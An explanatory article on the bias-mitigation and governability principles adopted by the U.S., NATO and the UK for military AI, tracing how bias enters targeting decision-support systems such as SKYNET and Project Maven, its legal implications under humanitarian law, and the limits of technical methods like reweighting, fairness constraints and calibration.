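# Bias mitigation and governability in military AI

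## What do the two principles require, and of which systems?

Bias mitigation and governability are two of the principles that armed forces have adopted for their use of artificial intelligence (AI). Bias mitigation commits a military to look for and reduce unintended systematic errors in its AI systems. Governability commits it to keep those systems under human direction, so that people can notice unintended behaviour and correct a system or switch it off. The U.S. Department of Defense adopted versions of both principles in 2020, and NATO did so in 2021. The United Kingdom published its own set in 2022. The principles cover every kind of military AI, including software that sorts candidates for promotion. They matter most in targeting, where a machine's advice can contribute to somebody's death even though a person makes the decision.

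### From sensor data to a decision

A decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends or ranks options for a person who decides. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish its possible functions: flagging relevant information, forecasting events such as enemy troop movements, and proposing an action, for instance by nominating a target. Older systems followed rules that experts had written. The current debate concerns systems built with machine learning, in which software extracts statistical patterns from large numbers of examples.

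Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condense several published military doctrines into a targeting cycle with four phases. Commanders set the goals. Staff then identify targets, list them and choose the means of attack. Forces carry out the mission, and afterwards its effect is assessed. In practice the phases overlap and sometimes run in reverse order.

Suppose that a force wants to stop an armed group from firing rockets out of one district. People set that goal; in 2025 Blanchard and Bruun still thought AI support for setting such goals was more an aspiration than a reality. Drone cameras and intercepted phone signals then produce far more material than analysts can review. The software links the records that seem to belong to one person, compares that person's movements and contacts with those of people the force already suspects, and produces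 a score. If the score passes a threshold that somebody set earlier, the person goes onto a list ranked by score and perhaps by supposed importance. An analyst reviews the entry's evidence on screen and either drops the entry or passes it on. Other software may suggest a munition or estimate how many civilians are nearby. A commander approves or refuses the attack. During the mission, a tracking tool may update the person's location, and another tool may later help assess the damage.

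A person makes the decision, but by the time the commander looks at the entry, other people have already decided which records count, what "suspected" means and how high to set the threshold, perhaps months earlier. The ranking also affects which candidates the analyst looks at, and nobody reviews the people who never appear on the screen.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action, although an operator may be able to override it. If it classifies a civilian as a combatant, an attack follows unless something prevents it. The same mistake in a decision-support system causes harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun therefore describe the risk from autonomous weapons as direct and the risk from decision support as indirect.

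The same system can be a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon, depending on how it is used. For example, operators can switch the American Patriot air-defence system from manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, to automatic mode, in which the system engages on its own. A decision-support system also becomes, in effect, an autonomous weapon when operators habitually approve every recommendation without examining it.

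Governments differ on whether they treat autonomy in weapons separately from their AI principles. The United States has had a separate directive on autonomy in weapons since 2012. Stanley-Lockman points out in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (2021) that this lets it handle its AI principles on another policy track. Britain covers both in one document, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). The ministry rejects weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", and states that it neither has nor intends to develop fully autonomous weapons. It does not require a person to watch in real time and accepts that limits people set in advance can be enough, since a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles may need defences that fire faster than a crew could react.

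### Counting the errors

Any argument about bias in such a system requires a way to count mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the district described earlier has 10,000 adults, of whom 100 are combatants. We can sort these adults into four groups by whether they are combatants and how the software classifies them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 90 | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
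| Civilians | 495 (false positives) | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of the population that belongs to the target category, here 1%. The false positive rate is the share of civilians whom the system wrongly flags, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of combatants whom it misses, here 10%. Precision is the share of flagged people who are combatants, here 90 out of 585, or about 15%. A supplier could truthfully advertise this system as 95% accurate, because it classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 people correctly, even though about five in six of the people it flags are civilians.

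The reason is the base rate. If p stands for the base rate, d for the share of combatants detected and f for the false positive rate, then

precision = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p)).

If the same software is used in a place where one adult in five is a combatant, and d stays at 90% and f at 5%, precision rises to about 82%. A precision figure from one place therefore cannot be assumed to hold in another.

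Bias arises when the errors fall unevenly across groups. Suppose that 1,000 of the 9,900 civilians belong to a minority. The 495 false positives might consist of 267 people from the majority and 228 from the minority. The false positive rate would then be 3% for the majority and nearly 23% for the minority, a gap that the overall rate of 5% does not show. Missed combatants matter too, since they may go on to kill soldiers or civilians. A lower threshold will usually catch more of them but also produce more false alarms, so choosing the threshold requires a judgement, which statistics alone cannot settle, about how to weigh the risks to different people.

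### Where the wording came from

The American principles began with the Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee advising the Secretary of Defense and chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly the head of Google. The Department of Defense asked it for proposals in July 2018. Over the next fifteen months, according to Stanley-Lockman, the Board held public listening sessions, expert roundtables, a tabletop exercise and a classified session in which participants attacked the draft. Its proposals, published in October 2019, were that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Department adopted all five labels in February 2020, in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, but changed the text beneath them. The United States changed its policy on military AI in 2026, but the 2020 wording is still the natural one to compare with the other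 two.

The supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* explains that the Board chose "equitable" over "fair" because the Department wants an advantage over any opponent and holds that fights should not be fair. The Board also thought that this principle might apply more to non-combat systems than to combat ones, because the Department already intends to harm its adversaries where that is lawful.

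That reasoning overlooks civilians whom a system has misclassified, who are not adversaries and whom nobody intended to harm. The Board seems to have accepted this a few paragraphs later, where it asked for systems that minimise harmful effects on civilians. Targeting was also a concern from the start. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* presented the equity principle as a response to concerns about bias in target identification, which protesting Google employees had raised.

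NATO has six principles, of which governability and bias mitigation are the last two. Britain has five. The table sets out the operative phrases.

| | Defense Innovation Board, 2019 | U.S. Department of Defense, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | UK Ministry of Defence, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty about bias | "avoid unintended bias" | "minimize unintended bias" | "minimise any unintended bias" | "mitigate the risk of unexpected or unintended biases or harms" |
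| Where it applies | systems "that would inadvertently cause harm to persons" | "AI capabilities" | development, use and data sets | first rollout, and later changes or redeployment |
| What people or systems should detect | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" | "unintended consequences" | no separate clause; staff must be able to audit systems or outputs |
| How control works | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" | steps "such as disengagement or deactivation" | "clearly defined means" of human control throughout the life cycle |

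The change from "avoid" to "minimize" is a realistic concession. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, holds that no AI system can reach zero risk of bias. But the text sets no numerical limit for "minimize", so nobody can tell from it whether a gap of 3% against 23%, or one of 3% against 4%, would be a breach.

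The Department also widened the duty to address bias by dropping the Board's limitation to systems that would inadvertently harm persons. The duty now covers a biased system for predicting engine failures, even if nobody gets hurt. By contrast, the Department's cut to the governable principle removed a specific emphasis. The Board had singled out "escalatory" behaviour because it was concerned about fast exchanges between machines that leave commanders no time to back down. The Department kept only the general phrase "unintended behavior".

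The texts also differ in who carries the duty. The American text binds "the Department", while the British one binds "those responsible for AI-enabled systems", a phrase that leaves open who they are. NATO's sentence about bias doesn't specify who will take the steps it describes. The British duty also extends further in time than the others, continuing as systems "learn, change or are redeployed".

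### Three senses of bias

In statistics, bias is a systematic distortion that, unlike random error, does not cancel out over many measurements. This sense of the word implies no blame. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a self-driving car that performs better in London because its training data came from there. The Defense Innovation Board went further, writing that "not all bias is bad" and that it wanted systems biased towards finding enemy combatants.

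In the second, social sense, bias means unfair treatment of people according to traits such as ethnicity, gender or disability. Blanchard and Bruun find that states which raise bias in international talks mostly mean this kind, but these states have not agreed on a definition and have argued over whether bias can be wanted or intended. Blanchard and Bruun propose defining it as systematically skewed performance that leads to "unjustifiably different behaviours" depending on social characteristics.

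The third, automation bias, is the user's tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Even if the software is free of any skew, the user may still accept its random mistakes. Schwartz and colleagues cover all of this by dividing AI bias into systemic, statistical and human kinds, and they object that most remedies so far deal only with the computational part.

In practice, a system or data set can have one kind of bias without the other. A threat-detection tool that learned from rural images and fails in cities has a statistical bias, whether or not it harms one social group more than another. A data set that records past strikes with perfect accuracy can still carry a social bias if the force watched one community far more closely than the rest and so found more targets there. Comparing the data with the historical record would not reveal this bias.

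Policy texts mix the meanings. NATO first promises to minimise "any unintended bias", which sounds like the broad statistical sense, but a few paragraphs later describes the aim as reducing biases against "individual traits, such as gender, ethnicity or personal attributes". The rural tool falls under NATO's bias principle on the broad reading, but may fall under the separate principle of reliability on the narrow one. The UK Ministry of Defence likewise starts with unexpected biases of any sort, then names discriminatory outcomes as its particular concern. A training card for British developers, *What does Bias and Harm Mitigation mean in the context of AI*, puts inclination, prejudice, distortion and inaccuracy into one definition.

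The confusion matters in practice because each sense of "bias" calls for a different check. An evaluator can check for statistical bias by comparing outputs with the truth. Checking for social bias means making the same comparison for each group, which requires data on group membership that a force may not have. Finding automation bias requires watching people use the system, as experimenters have done.

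The adjective "unintended" is also ambiguous. It allows the deliberate preference for combatants that the Board had in mind, which seems sensible. But suppose that designers knowingly treat being a man of fighting age as evidence of being a combatant, and the resulting errors fall on civilian men. One can argue that this bias is unintended because the designers intended the indicator and not the errors, or that it is intended because they foresaw the errors and accepted them. Blanchard and Bruun's definition avoids this problem by using the word "unjustifiably", which makes the test whether the bias is justified, whatever the designers had in mind. Under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants applies to intended and unintended design choices alike, and all three sets of principles leave existing legal obligations unchanged.

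### What governability consists of

The American and NATO texts on governability use almost the same wording, and together they contain four abilities. The first is that a system serves its intended function. Everything else depends on this, because nobody can call behaviour unintended without a record of what people intended. Both texts support it with a separate principle of reliability, which requires explicit and well-defined uses. If a unit starts using a tool approved for ranking vehicles to rank people, the tool is no longer governed in this sense, even if it runs perfectly.

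Only NATO's version of the governability principle includes human–machine interaction. It requires the interaction to be "appropriate" without specifying further. In 2016, during talks on autonomous weapons, American diplomats defended the same word by arguing that no single level of human judgement suits every system. That argument is reasonable, since a missile-defence battery does need different arrangements from a target list that staff compile over weeks. But such an open-ended term makes it hard for an outsider to show that a given arrangement is inappropriate.

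The Defense Innovation Board wanted systems to detect when they are operating outside the conditions they were built for, and then either stop or refer the matter to a human operator. It considered this important for high-risk uses in immature fields and less important elsewhere. It also asked developers to list possible failures in advance, including enemy manipulation and breakdowns in cooperation between people and machines.

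The last ability is disengagement or deactivation. The Board considered requiring that people always be able to disable an AI system completely, but decided against it. Militaries already use weapons without AI that nobody can call back after a certain point, and the Board feared that a stricter standard for AI might constrain the Department. The principle therefore requires less than the off switch people often imagine. It also covers only the ability to disengage or deactivate a system, and neither text obliges anyone to use that ability at a given level of error.

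Switching off a decision-support system is technically easy, since an analyst can close the program, but dealing with the outputs it has already produced is harder. Suppose a unit discovers on Friday that its ranking tool has been misreading one village since Monday. Deactivating the tool stops new nominations, but does not remove the entries already on the target list or correct other databases that have taken in the tool's scores. To undo the damage, staff need to know which outputs went where, which falls under another principle, traceability.

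Britain has no principle called governability. Its nearest equivalent is under "Responsibility", where the UK Ministry of Defence requires the officer who takes charge of a system to refuse it unless satisfied that the available control matches the risks. The ministry's later policy, *JSP 936 Part 1*, is based on "meaningful human control". The British approach relies on the judgment of a named person, while the American one relies on properties that engineers build in. Each could fail where the other would work, because an officer may be satisfied too easily and a crew may lack the authority to use a well-engineered stop function.

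### Why each principle needs the other

According to the British training card, people can mitigate a bias only once they have recognised and understood it. In the invented district, nobody will notice the excess of false positives among the minority unless somebody later learns which of the flagged people were civilians and sorts the results by group. That information may never arrive. The Defense Innovation Board conceded that for predictive tools there may be no ground truth, meaning no reliable record of the right answer to compare with the output. Staff would then have no reason to use the stop function, even though it works and they have the authority to use it.

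Automatic monitoring is only a partial safeguard against bias. The kind of monitor the Board had in mind compares current conditions with those in which developers tested the system, and raises an alarm when the two diverge. It can detect when the rural tool is used in the city. But a bias that was already in the training and test data does not trigger the alarm, because the system still treats the minority as it did when it passed its tests.

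In their paper on bias, Blanchard and Bruun warn that fast decision-making, together with automation bias, leaves people fewer chances to spot and correct a skewed output. An analyst with an hour for each entry might notice that the same few streets keep turning up, but would probably miss it with only a minute. Each approval would still go on record as independent human confirmation of the machine's judgement. If developers later train the next version on those approvals, they reintroduce the error through data that people appear to have verified.

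Bias mitigation also depends on governability. A developer may remove every bias that testing can find, but the force may then move the system to a new district, feed it new data or connect it to another tool. Each of these changes can introduce a bias that was not there at release. The earlier mitigation does not address that new bias, so the force needs people who can notice the change and withdraw the system.

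## How does bias get into targeting support, and whom does it harm?

Blanchard and Bruun trace bias in military AI to society, to developers' choices and to the way people use a finished system. In practice these sources overlap, so it is easier to follow a system from the collection of its data to the use of its results. This can be done in unusual detail for SKYNET, a U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) program that searched Pakistani phone records for couriers who served al-Qaeda's leaders. The Intercept published the agency's June 2012 slides about the program as *SKYNET* (2015). The slides show how its designers worked, but not which strikes, if any, relied on it. SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* questioned claims that the program had killed thousands of people.

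### From the first data to the next model

The NSA scanned about 55 million phone identities that had been active in Pakistan and had not left the region. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* points out that Pakistan had more than 180 million citizens, so most of them had no number of their own in the data. People without a phone could not come under suspicion this way, but they would also go uncounted if a force used the same records to estimate how many civilians live near a target. A family sharing one handset might look like a single person who travels a lot.

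Governments tend to consider only bias in the data. Their 2023 call to action on responsible military AI, for example, mentioned "potential biases in data". *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems* (2024), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), argues that this focus is too narrow because bias extends far beyond the data.

The next step is labelling the examples that the software learns from. The NSA had seven known couriers. For comparison, it drew 100,000 random Pakistani phones and assumed that none belonged to a target. That assumption was probably harmless, since very few random phones would belong to couriers. But seven examples are too few to represent how couriers behave. Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group told SC Magazine that the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative. To get more examples,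 NSA staff searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the phones with "interesting" travel patterns. The model also used travel patterns, so staff had partly chosen the new examples to fit the theory behind the model.

People can also be mislabelled after an attack. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* describes Operation Haymaker, an American campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan. In five months of 2012, its 27 airstrikes killed 155 people whom the military recorded as "enemy killed in action". The military counted only 19 intended targets in the strikes' results, and its table does not show whether the 155 include them.

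An intelligence source told The Intercept that staff labelled dead men of military age as enemies unless evidence proved otherwise. The legal site Lawfare disputes the inference that everyone killed other than the target was an unknown bystander, and some may well have been fighters. The label doesn't show which of them were, because staff applied it by default. A model trained on such records would learn to label men near a target as enemies.

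Where fighters wear no uniform, designers also need proxies, which are indirect signs that someone is a combatant. SKYNET used 80 measurements of travel and phone use. Among the phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring one probably belonged to an Al Jazeera journalist. A reporter who interviews militants may well travel and make contacts much as a courier does. The slide showing this result also gave the journalist's number in an American terrorism database, so staff may have seen the match as a success.

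Age and sex are cruder proxies. Juliette François-Blouin, in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* (2022), accepts that most fighters are men but objects to treating "military-age men" as a target category. In the hypothetical district described earlier, if half of the 10,000 adults are men and all 100 combatants are among them, learning that somebody is a man raises the chance that he is a combatant only from 1% to 2%. Blanchard and Bruun explain that deleting sex or ethnicity from the data does not solve the problem, because software can pick up the same pattern from other details.

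Designers also decide what the software should do well. The NSA reported a false alarm rate of 0.18% at first and 0.008% with the extra examples, both at a setting that missed half the couriers. Across 55 million phones, these rates would produce about 99,000 and 4,400 false alarms. If Pakistan had 1,000 such couriers, a figure chosen only for illustration, about one flagged phone in 200 would belong to a courier at the first rate and one in ten at the second.

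Staff also found that the agency was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones, and concluded that they were "on the right track". This count measures agreement with earlier suspicions, which may themselves have been biased. The Australian Army Research Centre, which the Lieber Institute article cites, warns that machine learning tends to reduce the influence of unusual cases in the training data. This disadvantages small groups when a model is trained to minimise total errors, because getting their cases right reduces that total very little.

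A system can then lose accuracy when it is used in a new place. Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began by detecting people and vehicles in drone video, may be an example. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that developers first trained the program's models on thousands of hours of footage from Somalia, and that the military introduced it in Iraq and Syria in December 2017. Clothing, buildings and traffic differ between these countries, though no published test shows how much this affected Maven. Conditions can also change within one place, for instance when fighting displaces people or alters their daily routes. Some systems keep learning from their users and may start to reproduce one analyst's preferences.

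Past strikes also become data for later decisions. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi recounts that it killed two men on their way home from work at an olive press and that a third lost an arm. The military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. If developers took the official record as the truth, they would count this detection as correct, but whether they did so is not public.

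Corrections often depend on outsiders. The military used Maven to help identify targets for strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had caused one civilian casualty, and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, identified the person as a 20-year-old student. The Intercept (2020) reported that U.S. Africa Command agreed to reassess earlier strikes in Somalia in light of Airwars's findings. The command later stopped sharing information about civilian harm, according to Common Dreams.

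Wrongly targeting someone as a militant can even turn him into one. Early in the Afghan war, a business rival falsely accused the timber trader Haji Matin of being a militant. American forces bombed his home and killed several of his relatives, and he became a powerful insurgent leader. A later check of the records would show that he was an insurgent, which would seem to confirm the original tip. People made this mistake without AI, but a model trained on the resulting records would reproduce it.

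### Seen as a threat, or not seen at all

SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes two ways bias harms civilians. The software may misidentify them as lawful targets, or it may fail to detect them.

Targeting software can misidentify many kinds of people as threats if it does not account for their habits or disabilities. Bruun and Bo, summarising the SIPRI report, give the example of software that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status in a place where migrant workers commonly use them, an error that follows class and occupation. Armed men may be hunting or attending a festival, and a religious gathering may resemble activity at a command post. Software may also classify shouting or a failure to respond as hostile when the person has a psychosocial or sensory impairment.

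Language can also introduce bias. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional story based on existing technology, software translates a text message from a regional dialect as "launching soon". The analyst cannot read the dialect and has no translator available. The sender's contacts and journeys then contribute to a score of seven out of ten, enough for the system to classify him as a member of the opposing army. The story shows how one doubtful translation can prompt a search for further suspicious details, though it is not evidence of how often this happens.

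The failure to detect civilians is better documented, although most of the evidence comes from research on self-driving cars. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four sets of street images. On average, the share of children the detectors missed was 20.14% higher than the share of adults. The overall gaps by sex and skin tone were only 1.19% and 0.44%, but at night the detectors missed women more often than men. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier work that found a higher miss rate for people with darker skin, so the result seems to depend on the detectors and images. Li and colleagues could compare skin tones only in the American images, because the European ones showed too few dark-skinned people. A shortage of data can therefore cause a bias and also prevent anyone from measuring it. These figures do not carry over directly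 to drones, which film people from above and often from far away.

People with disabilities are scarce in such data. *PMMA* (2026) notes that few public datasets distinguish pedestrians who use wheelchairs, walkers or canes. One specialised collection of more than 17,000 images comes from indoor settings such as hospitals, according to *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025). The gap is more serious in war, when the share of people with disabilities can rise from around 16% to as much as 30%, according to figures cited by SIPRI. A tool that used the peacetime share to estimate how many residents would need help leaving a building could miss almost half of those who need it.

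Software that counts phones to estimate how many civilians are present can also miss people too poor to own one. It may misjudge the risk even to the people it does count. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a tool that takes the male body as standard may misjudge a weapon's effects on other bodies. Software trained to recognise only Western churches may likewise miss other protected buildings.

The two harms can fall on the same person. If a system mistakes a young civilian man near a target for a combatant, he is also left out of the estimate of civilian casualties, and the attack looks less harmful than it is.

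### When does a biased output break the law?

SIPRI observes that no rule of international humanitarian law mentions bias. A biased output is not in itself a breach. Whether there is a breach depends on what people do with the output, and much depends on whether they could reasonably have foreseen the bias and what they did to check for it.

The duty of distinction forbids attacks directed at civilians. If a system wrongly nominates a civilian as a target and an analyst rejects the nomination, nobody breaches this duty because no attack follows. If a commander approves the nomination after every feasible check and the person later turns out to have been a civilian, the honest mistake does not normally breach it either. It is harder to say whether using a faulty targeting criterion does. Some experts hold that general profiles cannot satisfy a duty that requires individual assessment, while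 others think the law gives forces broad discretion. SIPRI concludes that this discretion does not cover an unreasonable criterion that produces foreseeable and systematic errors. A plausible example is treating every group of armed men as fighters in a region where the force knows that people hunt.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that codifies many of these rules, also requires forces to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The treaty does not say how much doubt is enough, but Britain declared when ratifying it that only substantial doubt counts. Even by Britain's standard, a flag in the invented district could not justify an attack by itself, because about 85% of the people flagged are civilians. Bias also makes a flag weaker evidence against members of the minority. Suppose that ten of the 100 combatants belong to the minority and that the software finds 90% of the combatants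 in each group. A flagged member of the majority then has a 23% chance of being a combatant, compared with 4% for a flagged member of the minority. An officer who treats the two flags alike gives the minority less benefit of the doubt without realising it.

Recording unidentified dead men as enemies reverses this presumption on paper. The legal duty governs the decision to attack, so a label applied afterwards does not itself breach that duty, but it can hide a breach that has already happened.

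A biased output is most likely to engage the duty to take precautions, which requires planners and commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target. In SIPRI's analysis, people breach this duty if they act on a flawed recommendation without considering bias or checking further, and negligence can be enough for a breach. Missing a bias that no feasible check would have revealed does not by itself breach the duty. What is feasible depends on the time and sources available, but a second source helps only if it is independent of the first. Comparing two scores that are both based on phone records would probably repeat the error.

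The duty of constant care is broader and applies throughout military operations. SIPRI argues that it also covers the design of a system, so leaving whole population groups out of the data would show a failure to comply. Bruun and Bo infer that reducing bias may be a legal obligation as well as good practice. On this view, a force could fail to meet the duty by fielding a tool without asking whom its data leaves out, but not merely because some bias remained after serious efforts to find and limit it. States have not yet settled how much effort the duty requires.

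A biased tool can contribute to civilian deaths in an attack that complies with the rule on proportionality. The rule forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Suppose a tool reports four civilians in a building and misses six who have no phones. If the commander had no reason to doubt the figure and took feasible precautions, the deaths of all ten do not by themselves make the attack unlawful. If the commander knew that the tool counted people by their phones and used it in a poor district anyway, the estimate was unreasonable. Even then, the attack breaches this rule only if the harm the commander should have expected was excessive.

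### Does "bias mitigation" weaken these duties?

Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, argues that the term "bias mitigation" is itself harmful. International law prohibits discrimination absolutely and requires states to eliminate it, whereas mitigation requires only demonstrable efforts to reduce it. This turns a duty to achieve a result into a duty to follow a process, so a state could keep using a discriminatory system as long as it was less biased than before.

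The criticism is accurate about the wording, since a force can point to the steps it has taken whatever the outcome. But the principles leave existing law unchanged, so they cannot formally replace a stricter duty. Officials may still come to treat the principle as the whole standard. As evidence of this danger, Kgomosotho cites the period after the attacks of September 2001, when states used new terms such as "expanded imminence" to reshape the rules on the use of force. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns of a similar shift in practice, as states accept statistical outputs in place of legal judgement.

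The legal argument is strongest for people already in a force's power, such as prisoners. They are clearly protected by the prohibition on "adverse distinction", the closest humanitarian law comes to a rule against bias. According to SIPRI, it is unsettled whether the prohibition also applies to targeting. Several of the main targeting duties already require what is feasible or reasonable, so they are closer to mitigation than Kgomosotho allows. Kgomosotho also holds that most "unintended engagements", another term in American policy, are indiscriminate attacks that the law already bans. That claim is too broad if it includes honest mistakes made after proper checks.

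### If bias cannot be removed, is unaided judgement better?

In *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, the campaigner Acheson (2025) draws a more radical conclusion, that states should keep AI out of their armed forces. Acheson argues that AI amplifies human bias and that designers may deliberately program systems to target people with certain traits. Acheson points to "signature strikes", in which American drones attacked people because of observed behaviour without knowing who they were, and to reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that marked suspected militants in Gaza.

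SIPRI agrees that nobody can remove bias entirely but recommends limits on use instead of a general ban. Nobody can remove bias from human analysts either, so this point alone is not enough to choose between a ban and limits. Campaigners also need to show that AI makes the harm worse or harder to correct. There are good reasons to expect this in some cases, because a flaw in a shared model affects every file it scores, while one analyst's prejudice affects only the files that analyst reads. But the size of the bias varies. The street-image tests found a large gap for children and a very small overall gap for skin tone. Technical methods can also narrow some gaps, though each has limits.

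Defenders of decision support reply that it should be compared with people working unaided. They are right that people are biased. In a 2009 study described in the Lieber Institute article, American cadets in a rapid shooting exercise responded faster and more accurately to pictures of guns when a picture of a Middle Eastern man in traditional clothing came first. The bombing of Haji Matin's home followed a false accusation that people believed. Even *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) that mainly warns of risks, accepts that decision support can sometimes help protect civilians.

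However, the fact that humans are biased does not show that the software reduces harm. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan for the U.S. military, found that drone strikes were ten times more likely to kill civilians than strikes by conventional aircraft. He attributed this partly to the narrow view through a drone's camera. Many people had assumed that drones were the more precise weapon, so claims of greater precision need to be checked against actual results.

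Shabibi tried to check Maven's effect on civilian harm in Somalia and found that harm increased after the program was introduced, with no evidence that Maven had reduced it. This weakens confident claims that Maven reduces harm, but it does not prove that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that used Maven is still classified, and the United States had also relaxed its targeting standards. The Intercept reported that the relaxed standards could lead the United States to count more dead civilians as combatants.

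A fair comparison would give similar cases to analysts with and without the software, establish independently who was a civilian, and count both kinds of error for each group. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment that compared future American officers with members of the public, notes that there is little behavioural research on automation bias in military settings. The experimenters could set the right answer in advance because the target was hypothetical, but investigators of a real campaign would first have to find out who the dead were.

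## Which methods reduce bias, and what does each guarantee?

Reducing bias, like measuring it, requires cases with known correct answers, sorted by group. The developer can then change the data, the training or the way people use the finished score. Each method improves one quantity, such as the false positive rate, and guarantees that improvement only for the groups the developer specified and for people who resemble those in the data.

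### Changing the data

Collecting more data can reduce bias when a dataset has too few examples of a group. If a detector misses wheelchair users because its training images showed few of them, several thousand new images will probably narrow the gap, and testers can check whether they did. SIPRI recommends datasets that match the place of use, including its religious minorities, family structures and dialects. Smaller, local datasets may also make it easier for users to notice a bias. More data doesn't help when the labels are wrong and the new data is labelled the same way. For example, if a force records dead men as enemies by default, another year of the same records won't fix a model trained on them.

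Collecting this data also exposes civilians to surveillance. To represent a minority's phone habits, a force has to intercept the minority's phones. Some of the experts whom SIPRI cites call surveillance the flip side of contextualised data. Better data may protect people from being mistaken for fighters, but it also gives the force detailed records of their lives. Companies also train many of the underlying models before anyone knows where a military will use them, so they can't know which local details matter.

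Surrender is rare, and SIPRI notes that datasets often contain too few examples of it. Developers can fill such gaps with synthetic data, by simulating scenes or altering real images. This works best where physics determines how something looks, such as a wheelchair seen from above at dusk. It works less well for behaviour, because a simulation contains only what its designers know. SIPRI gave a group of experts a hypothetical case in which developers had trained a munition to hold fire when it detected arms raised above the head. Several objected that gestures of surrender differ between cultures. Adding a million synthetic figures with raised arms would help the munition recognise that gesture but not others.

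Reweighting changes how much each example counts in training, without changing the data, so that a large group doesn't dominate. In the invented district of 10,000 adults, the majority outnumbers the minority by about nine to one. Counting each error on a member of the minority nine times gives the two groups about equal weight in training. The method takes little extra computation and works with most kinds of machine learning. It does not guarantee any particular error rates, so developers have to measure the gap in error rates between the groups again afterwards and may need to try several weights.

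Weights also cannot add information. The district has only ten combatants from the minority. If each is counted nine times, the software still has only ten people to learn from, and it may treat one man's odd habit as typical. A force could also use weights to correct for uneven surveillance, by giving less weight to records from the community it watched most closely. But it would need to know how much more closely it had watched that community, and weighting still could not add the people it never recorded.

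### Changing the training

Developers can also write a fairness requirement into the training itself. With f₁ and f₂ as the false positive rates of two groups and ε as the largest gap they will accept, the task becomes:

minimise total errors, subject to |f₁ − f₂| ≤ ε.

In practice, the training program counts errors, adds a penalty for the gap between groups, and raises the penalty until the gap falls within the limit. This comes closer to a guarantee than reweighting does, because developers set the limit in advance. But training enforces the limit only on the training data. The gap should be similar among new people from the same population if each group had plenty of training examples, but it may be any size in a different population.

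The formula also doesn't specify how to close the gap. In the invented district, software could satisfy it by wrongly flagging 23% of civilians in both the majority and the minority, which would help nobody. A ceiling on each group's rate prevents this. A harder problem is that the constraint protects only the groups named in the formula. For example, a tool might be used on four equal-sized groups of civilians: northern men, northern women, southern men and southern women. If it wrongly flags 10% of northern men, 10% of southern women and nobody else, its false positive rate is 5% for men, women, northerners and southerners alike. The tool then satisfies a constraint that compares men with women and northerners with southerners, even though all the wrongly flagged civilians come from two of the four groups.

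Another approach is to remove proxies. Blanchard and Bruun explained that deleting ethnicity from the inputs isn't enough, since other details may reveal it. Developers can test for this by training a second model to predict a person's group from the remaining inputs, or from the score. If it predicts well, they delete or alter inputs until it does no better than chance. This shows only that the second model could not predict the group, and a better model might still do so.

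Removing a proxy can also backfire. If men in one community often carry guns to hunt, software that can't tell which community a man belongs to can't learn that a gun is weaker evidence there that he is a combatant. It may then flag more of the people the developers wanted to protect. Removing all information about group membership makes the software flag the same share of people in every group, which is called statistical parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers parity well suited to hiring or university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. It is just as hard to justify in targeting if one group really contains ten times as many combatants as another.

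### Changing the use of the score

A score is calibrated if, among people with a score of 0.8, 80% are combatants, and likewise for every other score. To calibrate a tool, developers take labelled cases that were not used in training, sort them by score, and replace each raw score with the share of combatants among the cases with that score. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) explains that scores should be calibrated within each group separately, because otherwise the same score stands for different probabilities in different groups, which gives an official a reason to treat two people with the same score differently.

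Calibration corrects misleading scores but doesn't make the software better at telling people apart. A tool that scored everyone in a district at the district's base rate would be perfectly calibrated but useless.

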